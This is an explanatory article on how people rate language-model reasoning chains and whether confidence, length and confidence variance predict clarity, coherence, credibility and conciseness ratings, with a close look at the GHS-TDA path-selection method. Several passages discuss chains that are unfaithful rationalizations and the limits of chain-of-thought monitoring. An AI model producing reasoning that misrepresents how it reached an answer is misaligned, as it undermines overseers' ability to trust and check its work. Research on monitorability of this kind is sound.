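# How people rate AI reasoning chains, and whether confidence and length predict the ratings

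## What readers are asked to rate, and what a machine can measure

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the series of written steps that a large language model produces before its answer. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the chain from the query before it (the question and any accompanying documents) and from the answer after it. They also note that a "step" has no fixed size. Some researchers split the text at every sentence and others at every blank line, so the same chain can have five steps in one study and twelve in another.

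Models write chains because doing so raises their accuracy on problems with several parts. But each step builds on the ones before it, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. A model also picks its words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different chains and sometimes two different answers. A system can therefore sample many chains for one problem, some of which may avoid the mistake, and choose among them. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N chains, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. In a more elaborate method, described in *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merge steps that mean the same thing, so that "2 + 2 = 4" in one chain and "the sum is four" in another become a single step. They then link the merged steps into a network and pick one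 route through it, which can combine pieces of several chains.

Both methods are forms of path selection, in which the system chooses one line of reasoning from many candidates. The chosen chain supplies the answer, and people may also read it when deciding whether to trust that answer. Developers usually judge a selection rule by how often the answer is right. That doesn't measure whether people find the chain easy to follow and worth believing, so human readers have to rate it. Because this is slow and expensive, it would help to know whether a number that a machine can compute, such as the chain's length or the model's confidence, predicts their ratings.

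### Four ratings for one small problem

A baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 60 rolls. How many are left? A model might produce this short chain:

> 84 − 60 = 24. Answer: 24.

Or it might produce this long one:

> The baker has 7 trays. Each tray holds 12 rolls, so there are 7 × 12 = 84 rolls in total. The baker sells 60 of them. Selling rolls reduces the number that remain, so subtraction is the right operation. That leaves 84 − 60 = 24 rolls. To check, 24 + 60 = 84, which matches the total. The answer is 24.

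A test that scores only the answer gives both chains full marks, but readers would see a difference. To try to capture such differences, Zhang and colleagues had three trained annotators follow a written rubric to score chains from 1 to 5 on clarity, coherence, credibility and conciseness. The body of their paper does not include the rubric, but the words have fairly plain meanings. Clarity is how easy the chain is to understand, coherence is how well each step follows from the steps before it, credibility is how believable the chain is, and conciseness is how free it is of needless material.

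The short chain would probably earn a 5 for conciseness and something like a 2 for coherence, because it doesn't explain where the 84 comes from. Lee and Hockenmaier give a nearly identical example, in which a step adds 42 to 16 but no earlier step explains the 42. They class such a step as incoherent even if the sum is right and a patient reader could work out the missing number from the question. The long chain would score higher on coherence and clarity but lower on conciseness, because it gives a reason for subtracting that few adults need. Its final check is harder to score, because one rater may consider it padding while another finds that it makes the chain more believable.

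Careful raters can disagree in this way too. Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence more subjective than the other criteria in their survey, and they cite a collection of science explanations that includes the line "A part of something is present in that something". One research team marked that line as a necessary step, while another marked it as unnecessary.

Conciseness also differs from length. A proof that needs all of its forty lines is long, but a reader could still fairly give it a 5 for conciseness. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores conciseness as one divided by the number of steps or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It measures redundancy separately, by comparing each step with the earlier ones, because a token count doesn't measure how much the text repeats itself.

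Other teams use different sets of ratings. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) prompts a language model to award 1 to 5 points each for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, of which only coherence is among the four ratings above. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the field's criteria into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, though their November 2025 version replaces groundedness with factuality. A finding that some signal predicts "reasoning quality" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which qualities the raters scored.

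### Readable, believable, right and faithful

Clarity, coherence, credibility and conciseness leave something out: whether the chain is correct. Here is another way to reach 24.

> There are 7 × 12 = 86 rolls. The baker sells 60, and 86 − 60 = 24. Answer: 24.

Both calculations are wrong, and the errors cancel. The sentences are plain, the method is sound and the answer is right, so a quick reader might well rate this chain highly for clarity and credibility. Real models produce chains like it. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, on which the share of invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. For this reason, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than judging how plausible a chain looks.

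Legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the text at all, is less demanding than any of these qualities. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) grade it from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Gibberish scores 0, as does a chain in a different language from the question, and a chain that is easy to follow throughout scores 4. They state that legibility does not measure the quality of the reasoning, since a confused chain that wanders down wrong paths can still be legible. The baker's chain with the cancelling errors would get a 4. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also reports that the models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their chains but still gave coherent final responses.

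Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to judge, because readers can't check it from the text alone. A chain is faithful if its text reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model saw the baker's problem many times in training and had, in effect, memorised the 24. It could still write the long chain above, which would be legible, believable and correct, but a poor guide to how the model got 24. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning.

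Researchers can measure this indirectly by testing how a step affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut a chain off after a given step, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, they compared two similar steps that a reader would have no reason to rate differently for clarity. One raises a possible mistake in the problem's setup, and the other raises a possible mistake in the coordinates of a point. The step about the setup left the model's chance of reaching its original answer unchanged, while the step about the coordinates raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

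These properties are easy to confuse because the terms for them are used in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps. In that sense, the long chain is faithful whatever went on inside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines "legibility" as the capacity to represent an AI agent's decision-making process in terms that people can understand. A readable chain that does not represent that process fails this definition, but it can score a 4 on the scale of Emmons and colleagues.

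The same confusion appears in applied research. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treat reasoning chains as a way to make a model interpretable. It objects that the chains often diverge from the model's actual decision process.

### Raw chains, summaries and explanations

What a person rates also depends on which text they see. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, gives an example with three texts, where the question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first writes a raw chain, which no setting returns to the developer. A different model then condenses the chain into a summary, three lines of division with remainders that end at 21. Finally, the original model writes its response, which begins by naming the Euclidean algorithm and explaining how it works. This response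 is an after-the-fact explanation for the user.

On Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, even the summary stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request, according to its guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra. In the guide's sample, the model answers a question about the capital of France in six words, and the summary of its reasoning is four sentences long. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries available on request for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. The V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek return the chain-of-thought text alongside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. All of these pages describe programming interfaces, and an outside company that builds an app on such an interface can show its users only what the interface returns.

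Someone who rates the visible reasoning of a Claude, GPT or Gemini model through these interfaces is therefore rating the summarizer's work along with the reasoning. The summarizer is most likely to affect ratings of clarity and conciseness, since it is meant to improve both. OpenAI and Google both report how many tokens of hidden reasoning a response used, so an outsider can learn the exact length of a raw chain without seeing it. A study that compared that token count with people's ratings of the summary would be measuring two different texts.

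Even a raw chain can be an after-the-fact explanation. It comes before the answer, but that shows only the order in which the model wrote them. Emmons and colleagues warn that when a task is too simple, the chain may be a rationalization unrelated to the real computation, so they restrict their own tests to hard problems. Du and colleagues similarly found that on easier sets of math problems, a smaller share of responses contained any step that clearly shifted the model's chances of reaching its final answer. The problem about the baker's rolls is very easy, so the long chain might well have played no real part in producing the answer.

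### Signals, agreement and correlation

Three machine-computed signals recur in this research. Confidence is the model's numerical estimate of how likely a step, a chain or an answer is to be right. Length is the number of steps, words or tokens in a chain. Variance of confidence is how much confidence differs from step to step within a chain.

Testing whether these signals predict a rating is useful only if raters agree reasonably well. If three people give the same chain a 2, a 3 and a 5, the average of 3.3 doesn't reflect a shared judgment. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. On a 1 to 5 scale, alpha can also count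 a gap between 4 and 5 as smaller than a gap between 1 and 5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is good and anything under about 0.67 is too weak to support firm conclusions.

The correction for chance can make a large difference. If two raters each give a 4 to nine chains in ten and a 5 to the rest, without looking at the text, they will match 82% of the time, but their alpha will be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues name alpha as their measure of agreement, though the body of their paper gives no value for it.

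A correlation coefficient describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's version uses rank order. If the longest chain got the lowest score for conciseness, the next longest the next lowest, and so on, the coefficient would be −1. It would be near 0 if conciseness scores tended neither to rise nor to fall with length. Zhang and colleagues computed persistence, which reflects how stable the loops are in their network of merged steps. Its Spearman correlation with whether the reasoning was correct was 0.349, which they label moderate.

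The squared correlation, a rough measure of strength, is about 0.12, so one ranking accounts for around an eighth of the variation in the other. In the same data, if one correct and one incorrect chain are picked at random, the correct one has the higher persistence 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That makes persistence useful for sorting large numbers of chains but unreliable for judging any single one. Both figures relate persistence to correctness, and they don't show whether readers would rate persistent chains higher.

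Problem difficulty could explain a correlation between chain length and low clarity ratings. Hard problems tend to need long chains, and they also tend to be hard to follow. Length could therefore predict low ratings across a mixed set of problems even if trimming a given chain would not make it clearer.

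## What confidence, length and variance measure

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four different numbers: the probability of the words in a chain, the probability of its answer, the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer, and a percentage that the model writes when asked. Length and variance also have several versions. Two versions of the same measure can rank a pair of chains in opposite orders, so readers can learn little from a claim that confidence predicts ratings unless they know which version was used.

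### Confidence in the wording

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far, and the system then draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole chain. That product is tiny for any real chain, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a question x and a chain r made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

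log p(r|x) = log p(t₁|x) + log p(t₂|x, t₁) + log p(t₃|x, t₁, t₂) + …

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise a chain's total log-probability and nearly always lowers it. A 200-token chain that averages −0.10 per token has a total of −20. A 400-token chain that averages −0.08 has a total of −32. Ranking by the total puts the first chain ahead, although the second has the more probable wording token for token. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, which is higher for the second chain.

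Both versions measure how predictable the wording is, not how likely it is to be true. If "so" and "therefore" fit equally well, each gets about half of the probability, and the chain's score drops as much as it would if the model were evenly split between two answers to a sum. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, has the same problem. According to the literature review in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark forks in the reasoning or just uncertainty.

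Confidence can also be estimated without output probabilities. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a predictor on the internal activations of older Llama models to judge whether each step was correct. Activations from some single attention heads, which are small components of the network, were enough to reach up to 85% accuracy. This "step confidence" is an estimate of correctness, and training the predictor requires labelled examples of right and wrong steps.

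### Confidence in the answer

A chain can be worded predictably and still leave the answer open. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, therefore add a second term, the probability of the answer y given the question and the chain:

score = log p(r|x) + log p(y|r,x)

To compute the second term, the method appends an instruction to output the final answer, then measures the probability of the answer that the chain reached. Without that instruction, the model might continue a chain about the baker's rolls with "24", "The answer is 24" or another check, and the probability would be split among these continuations. The first term is a sum over tokens, so the score favours short chains. The score's inventors acknowledge this and also test a version that divides by length.

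Agreement can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-consistency as a baseline. In this method, the system samples many chains and takes the most common answer. Suppose eight attempts at the baker's problem give 24 six times, 26 once and 36 once. The agreement on 24 is 6/8, or 0.75. Answer entropy also accounts for how the other answers are distributed. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the different answers, where p is each answer's share. Here it is about 0.74, compared with 0 if all eight attempts agree and 2.08 if all eight differ.

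Chains for the same problem that reach the same answer get the same agreement score. All three chains for the baker's problem in the previous section end in 24, so each scores 0.75, including the one with two cancelling errors. A researcher can use answer entropy to describe a particular chain by cutting it off at some point and sampling several endings from there.

Finally, the model can state its confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, told models to solve a question, reason about how sure they were, and choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". This works on models whose probabilities are hidden from outsiders, and stated confidence is the only kind that a reader can see in the text.

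### Length

Measured length depends on the unit. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. For this reason, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) measures length in characters.

A chain's raw length also depends on both its wordiness and the difficulty of its problem. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by dividing a chain's token count by the average for the same model's correct chains on the same question. A value of 0.5 means the chain is half the usual length for that problem. They sampled 16 chains per question on grade-school maths problems and found that lengths varied widely. About 8% of correct solutions from one model, DeepSeekMath-7B, were less than half the model's average length for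 the question.

### Variance, and one weak step

Suppose a method gives each step in two ten-step chains a confidence between 0 and 1. In the even chain, every step has a confidence of 0.90. In the uneven chain, nine steps have 0.98 and one has 0.18.

| Summary of the ten steps | Even chain | Uneven chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.24 |
| Lowest step | 0.90 | 0.18 |
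| Product | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The mean is identical, so it does not reveal the weak step. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Nine steps lie 0.08 away and one lies 0.72 away, which gives √((9 × 0.0064 + 0.5184)/10) = 0.24. The product also reveals the weak step, but it falls as the chain gets longer. Five steps at 0.85 have a product of 0.44, compared with 0.35 for ten steps at 0.90, even though each of the five is less certain.

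Averages over real chains have the same limitation. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores a chain by the confidence of its least confident stretch of tokens, the average confidence of its bottom 10% of stretches, or the confidence of its final portion. The *Filtered Reasoning Score* averages the probabilities of roughly the least probable tenth of a chain's tokens, on the grounds that most of the others are generic and of little use for distinguishing good chains from bad ones.

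The standard deviation has limits too. A chain with 0.50 at every step also scores 0, and moving the weak step from the start to the end doesn't change the score. The meaning of the score also depends on what is varying. Xiong and colleagues estimate the probability of each answer option after every sentence, and track the standard deviation of that estimate over the last few sentences. If the estimate runs 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.25, almost the same as for the chain with the weak step. But here the variation comes from the model moving towards an answer, which is the purpose of a chain. *ERR+* (2026) found a similar pattern in maths problems, where entropy fell more sharply over correct chains than over incorrect ones.

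*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) separates slow changes in token confidence from fast ones. Most of the variance comes from slow changes, but fast changes account for a larger share in incorrect chains than in correct ones. A single standard deviation combines the two. The paper also finds that confidence drops at words such as "Wait", by about 1.3 of the chain's standard deviations on a set of competition maths problems, and takes about 50 tokens to recover. The dip has the same shape in correct and incorrect chains. A high variance may therefore mean only that the model often reconsidered.

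A different quantity sometimes goes by the same name. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) measures the standard deviation of stated confidence across 16 repeated samples. This shows how repeatable the estimate is, but it doesn't describe the steps of any one chain.

### How well probability picks correct chains

Leang and colleagues sampled six chains per question and kept the one with the highest combined score. With Llama-3.1-8B on 500 competition maths problems, the chosen chain was correct 53.3% of the time, against 46.3% for a majority vote over six chains. At least one of the six chains was correct on 72.8% of the problems, so a perfect selector would have reached that score. With Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.7%. On models trained for long reasoning, the method beat the alternatives in 19 of 21 comparisons. One of the largest gains, from 47.8% to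 61.1%, came on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition with 30 problems, where it amounts to four more correct answers.

They also divided the Llama chains at the median of each term. Answers were correct 71.7% of the time when the chain and the answer both had high probability, 62.2% when only the chain did, 39.0% when only the answer did, and 31.6% when neither did. The chain's probability therefore seems to matter more than the answer's. But this comparison pools different questions, and easy questions tend to produce short chains, predictable wording and correct answers. The selection results avoid that problem because the six candidates all answer the same question.

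The selection still favors shorter chains. The top-ranked Llama chains averaged 16 sentences and the bottom-ranked ones 65. But Leang and colleagues report similar results when they divide by length, so the score isn't just picking the shortest chain. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) ran a similar check on another uncertainty signal, a count of "divergent" tokens identified using a second model. Even after dividing the count by length, accuracy fell from about 98% in the lowest tenth to about 50% in the highest.

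Published correlations of length and confidence with accuracy vary widely, largely because researchers compute them differently. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sorted chains into five groups by each signal and correlated the signal with the groups' accuracy. Averaged over 32 combinations of model and test, the correlation was −0.59 for token count and 0.53 for mean log-probability. Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter between individual chains, which makes the correlations stronger than they would be for single chains. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) correlated a token-confidence measure with accuracy without such grouping and found correlations between 0.20 and 0.37 in five models. Squaring these correlations shows that the measure accounts for 4% to 13% of the variation in accuracy.

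The figures from five groups are also fragile. Negative perplexity and mean log-probability must rank any set of chains identically, because perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability. Yet negative perplexity averaged only 0.22 in the same comparison, less than half the figure for log-probability. The direction also varied, and for one Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME, higher log-probability went with lower accuracy (−0.86).

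Learned combinations do better than fixed averages. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave a small network the sequence of token confidences without the question or the chain's text. The network separated correct from incorrect chains better than an average over the chain's final stretch did, and the most useful information was near the end. Xiong and colleagues used 32 features per sentence, including confidence, entropy, length and recent standard deviation, to decide whether to sample more than one chain. This used about 72% fewer tokens than full sampling and lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. They tested the numeric features together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of variance.

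### Length, failed steps and confident errors

Problem difficulty can create a false link between length and correctness, just as it can between length and clarity. Feng and colleagues collected 16 chains per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition maths questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. To remove the effect of difficulty, they subtracted each question's average length and average correctness from the values for its chains, then correlated the results. In most of the models, shorter chains were still more often correct, especially on the harder maths questions.

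They suspected that length was a proxy for something else. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each chain into a diagram of steps, then computed the share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. This failed-step fraction predicted errors more consistently than length did, and it did so in all ten models and on both sets of questions. When they sampled 64 chains per problem for the 2025 AIME and kept the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick. Picking the shortest chain produced a smaller gain for most models and none for GPT-OSS-120B.

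An editing experiment supports the idea that failed branches cause some of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues took incorrect chains from DeepSeek R1, cut them after the last failed branch, and let the model continue. It reached the correct answer 9.7% of the time with the failed branch left in, 23.8% with the branch deleted, and 22.6% with the branch replaced by a short summary. In GPT-OSS-120B, deleting the branch raised the rate from 16.5% to 27.3%.

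Picking the shortest chain reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero on a separate set of older competition problems. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen those problems in training, but they did not confirm it.

Answer entropy did much worse than length. The researchers stopped chains at several points, asked for a final answer eight times at each, and measured how much the answers varied. Entropy fell in much the same way and ended low whether the answer was right or wrong. They write that the models "end up confident—even when wrong", and they left entropy out of their correlation analysis. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that chains with correct answers did not always settle earlier than chains with wrong ones.

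This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the end of a chain is the most informative part. Both results may hold, because eight samples are too few to reliably show small differences in probability. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.97 in one chain and 0.9999 in another, all eight samples will usually agree in both, and the entropy will be zero, but the token probabilities will still differ. In a regression by Leang and colleagues for Qwen3-14B, each extra unit of the answer's log-probability roughly doubled the odds that the answer was correct.

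### Can readers rely on stated confidence?

Stated confidence can be too high or too low on average, or it can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and these problems need separate measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that were right. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. If a model's stated confidence is always 70% and 70% of its answers are right, its calibration error is a perfect 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and reflects both problems.

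Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. However, two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the paper's main tables, which looks like a copying error. On trivia questions, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 had a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for its counterpart. The counterpart chose one of the two highest confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers. The reasoning model spread its confidence estimates more widely but still rarely went below 55%.

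The same reasoning model was well calibrated on trivia, but on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54).

In the same study, Yoon and colleagues removed the detours and backtracking from the chains, leaving only the steps that led to the answer. Calibration error on trivia rose from 0.04 to 0.16, while accuracy hardly changed. The shorter chains would probably score higher for conciseness, but the model estimated its own reliability less accurately with them.

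Stated confidence looks even weaker when a model faces contradictory information. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and showed them a document with a false answer. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, the correlation between this rating and whether the model had known the fact beforehand was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its confidence 5 in 91% of cases. GPT-4o's ratings followed the fame of the subject more closely than the model's knowledge of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the widest range of ratings, but overall they were almost unrelated to whether it accepted the false answer, because the relationship reversed when the instructions changed.

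Jeripity Venkata nevertheless recommends that people who monitor models watch confidence rather than the written reasoning, because the reasoning barely changed when a model reversed its answer. It is reasonable to prefer confidence of the two, but a correlation of 0.134 is too weak to determine whether to believe any one answer. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, and the two studies used different tasks and scales, so neither gives a figure for current systems. Together they support little more than using stated confidence to sort many answers on familiar kinds of question.

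### Which ratings each signal could track

Everything so far concerns correct answers. Predicting readers' ratings is harder, because none of these formulas includes any information about the reader. Token probabilities depend on the model, the question and the text, agreement depends on other samples, and length depends only on the text. A twelve-year-old and a mathematician could rate the same chain very differently, but its confidence, agreement and length would be the same for both.

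Length is the measure most likely to predict a rating, and the rating it should predict best is conciseness. Padding adds words, so when chains solve the same problem by the same method, the longer one usually has more needless material. Relative length should predict conciseness better than a raw count, because a long proof would score poorly on a raw count even if it had no padding. Length should predict coherence less well, and longer chains may even be rated more coherent, because a short chain may leave out connecting steps.

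Mean log-probability might track clarity, because familiar phrasing is easy to predict and often easy to read. But repetition is also easy to predict, so the average may rise as a chain becomes more repetitive and boring to read.

For predicting coherence ratings, the lowest step confidence and the standard deviation look more promising than any average, since one jump in the argument can spoil a chain. But the steps where the model has low confidence can differ from the steps that trouble a reader. In the short chain for the baker's problem, "84 − 60 = 24", the reader wonders where the 84 came from. A capable model can multiply 7 by 12 without writing it down, and could well give "84" a high probability. In the chain with "7 × 12 = 86", the model would probably give "86" a very low probability, while a quick reader misses the error. The effect of variance is even harder to predict, because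 a dip in confidence at "Wait" may come with a detour that a reader finds muddled, or with a check that makes the chain more believable.

Confidence in the answer is naturally compared with credibility ratings, but the link is indirect because readers can't see log p(y|r,x). It could predict credibility only if either probable answers tend to be correct and readers can tell correct chains from incorrect ones, or the model writes differently when its answer is probable. Agreement can't distinguish between chains that share an answer. Readers do see stated confidence, and may respond to the claim itself whether or not it is well founded.

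These predictions follow from definitions, and only experiments with readers can test them. The experiments also have to separate the effects of the different signals. Leang and colleagues' highest-scoring Llama chains were about a quarter as long as the lowest-scoring ones, so if readers preferred them, the reason could be the model's confidence or the chains' shorter length.

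## A direct comparison of four ways to choose a path

Zhang and colleagues compared confidence and length with readers' ratings in a single experiment. For each problem, they merged many sampled chains into one network of steps and selected four routes through it: the shortest, the most confident, one chosen by people, and one chosen by their own method, GHS-TDA, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Because all four routes run through the same network, the way GHS-TDA builds it could affect every rating.

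### How the method merges chains

Suppose a model writes three chains for the baker's problem (7 trays of 12 rolls, 60 sold):

- Chain A: 7 × 12 = 84. Then 84 − 60 = 24.
- Chain B: The trays hold 84 rolls in total. Taking away 60 leaves 24. To check, 24 + 60 = 84.
- Chain C: 60 rolls fill 5 trays. That leaves 2 trays, and 2 × 12 = 24.

The method rewrites each step in a standard form, such as a bare equation, and compares the forms. If two steps score above 0.85 for similarity, it merges them into one point in the network. The first steps of chains A and B would probably merge, and so would their second steps. Chain C shares only its result with the others, so most of its steps would stay separate.

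Each point has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a progress score, which reflects how close the step is to the final answer. The confidence is a probability that the model reports for the step and the researchers calibrate on held-out examples. When steps merge, the method averages their confidence and keeps the highest progress score. For example, if the first step has a confidence of 0.96 in chain A and 0.90 in chain B, the merged step gets 0.93. The method also records which chains contributed to each point.

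A link joins two steps if one followed the other in a chain or if one uses the other. A language model also labels selected pairs of steps as supporting, refuting or neutral. On grade-school and competition maths problems, the finished network has about 80 to 120 nodes.

The results depend heavily on the similarity threshold. At 0.85, the method answered 83.9% of problems correctly. At 0.70, it merged steps with different meanings, and accuracy fell to 72.6%. At 0.95, it kept near-identical steps separate, and accuracy was 78.3%. Even at the default setting, the method can merge a wrong step with a right one because they look so similar. Zhang and colleagues describe this happening in arithmetic problems where the model wrote a wrong digit, such as 9 for 7. The method could merge "7 × 12 = 86" into "7 × 12 = 84" in the same way.

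### From the network to a skeleton

The next stage treats the steps as points in space and works out how far apart they are. The distance between steps i and j is a weighted sum:

d(i, j) = 0.6 × (difference in meaning) + 0.3 × (difference in position) + 0.1 × (uncertainty of i + uncertainty of j)

Difference in meaning is calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Position includes the progress score and the step's place in the network. Uncertainty is the negative logarithm of confidence, so a step with a confidence of 0.5 is further from other steps than one with a confidence of 0.95. A "refute" label places two steps far apart, and a "support" label places them closer together.

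The method then looks for structure using persistent homology, which finds features in a cloud of points and measures the range of scales over which each one lasts. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) describes the standard picture, in which a ball grows around every point at the same rate. At first every point is its own group. As the balls overlap, groups merge, and the technique records the radius at which each group disappears.

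Loops can also appear. *Euler Characteristic Tools For Topological Data Analysis* (2023) gives the example of points around a circle, where a loop forms once the balls join into a ring and disappears once they fill the middle. With twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches about 0.26 and the hole closes at 1, so the loop lasts for 0.74. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 also make a loop, but it forms at 0.5 and closes at about 0.71, so it lasts for only 0.21. Longer-lasting features are less likely to be accidents of where the points lie. Zhang and colleagues use a closely related technique that works directly from the distances between pairs of points.

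They interpret the groups as lines of reasoning and the long-lived loops as cross-checks, in which different chains reach the same result by different routes. In one example, several chains looked up the directors of two films and where each was born. The chains that did this correctly repeatedly reached the same facts and formed a long-lived loop. Chains that invented a director or skipped a check formed only weak, short-lived structures.

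The method turns these features into a readable chain, which the paper calls a skeleton, in four stages:

1. It cuts the network at a middling distance, so that it falls apart into clusters of related steps. It keeps clusters that have more than three steps and draw on at least two chains.
2. In each cluster, it starts at the step with the lowest progress score, ends at the step with the highest, and finds the route with the smallest total distance.
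3. If the cluster contains a long-lived loop, it adds a detour around the loop near the middle of the route.
4. If several clusters remain, it prefers those with loops, then those with longer-lived loops, then larger clusters, then those with shorter routes.

The answer comes from a weighted vote among the steps on the skeleton. Steps with higher confidence get more weight, and steps with many links get less.

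The resulting chain is a composite and may not match any single run of the model. For the baker's problem, a route could take "7 × 12 = 84" from chain A and the final check from chain B, which would read well. But another route could go from "84 rolls in total" straight to chain C's "That leaves 2 trays", skipping the step that explains where the other trays went.

Splicing also makes the confidence figures harder to interpret. The model generated each step's confidence figure after writing the earlier steps of one particular chain. In the composite, the same step may follow different text, which might have led to a different figure.

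### The four paths compared

The comparison used MATH, a collection of competition problems. The paper does not name the model used for this comparison, but the skeleton's accuracy matches the main result for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The last four rows give the three annotators' average scores out of 5.

| Measure | Shortest | Maximum-confidence | Human-selected | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
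| Accuracy | 75.2% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Steps | 5.8 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Mean confidence | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clarity | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Coherence | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Credibility | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Conciseness | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the reliability of a chain depends on how it fits into the whole set of sampled reasoning, which neither confidence nor length can measure. The table gives this claim reasonable support. The shortest path seems to leave out steps that readers need, and its coherence score is only 2.9. The maximum-confidence path is the longest, and the annotators found it the least concise. In the paper's examples, confident chains often mixed solving and checking, and added needless guesses. The skeleton for one algebra problem instead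 split an equation into non-negative and negative cases, as a person would.

The skeleton came within 0.1 of the human-selected path on every rating and scored 0.3 or 0.4 higher than the maximum-confidence path on each. If that result holds up, a system could automatically offer readers chains about as good as those they would pick themselves. This would take a lot of computing, since the method used about 51,000 tokens per MATH problem, compared with about 2,300 for a single chain.

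Surprisingly, the human-selected path scored 4.4 for conciseness with 9.2 steps, while the shortest path scored 4.3 with 5.8 steps. The difference of 0.1 is too small to mean much by itself, but if the ratings had simply followed length, the shortest path would have scored much higher. The annotators may not have counted a step as needless if removing it would have left a gap. Their overall opinion of a path may also have influenced each separate score.

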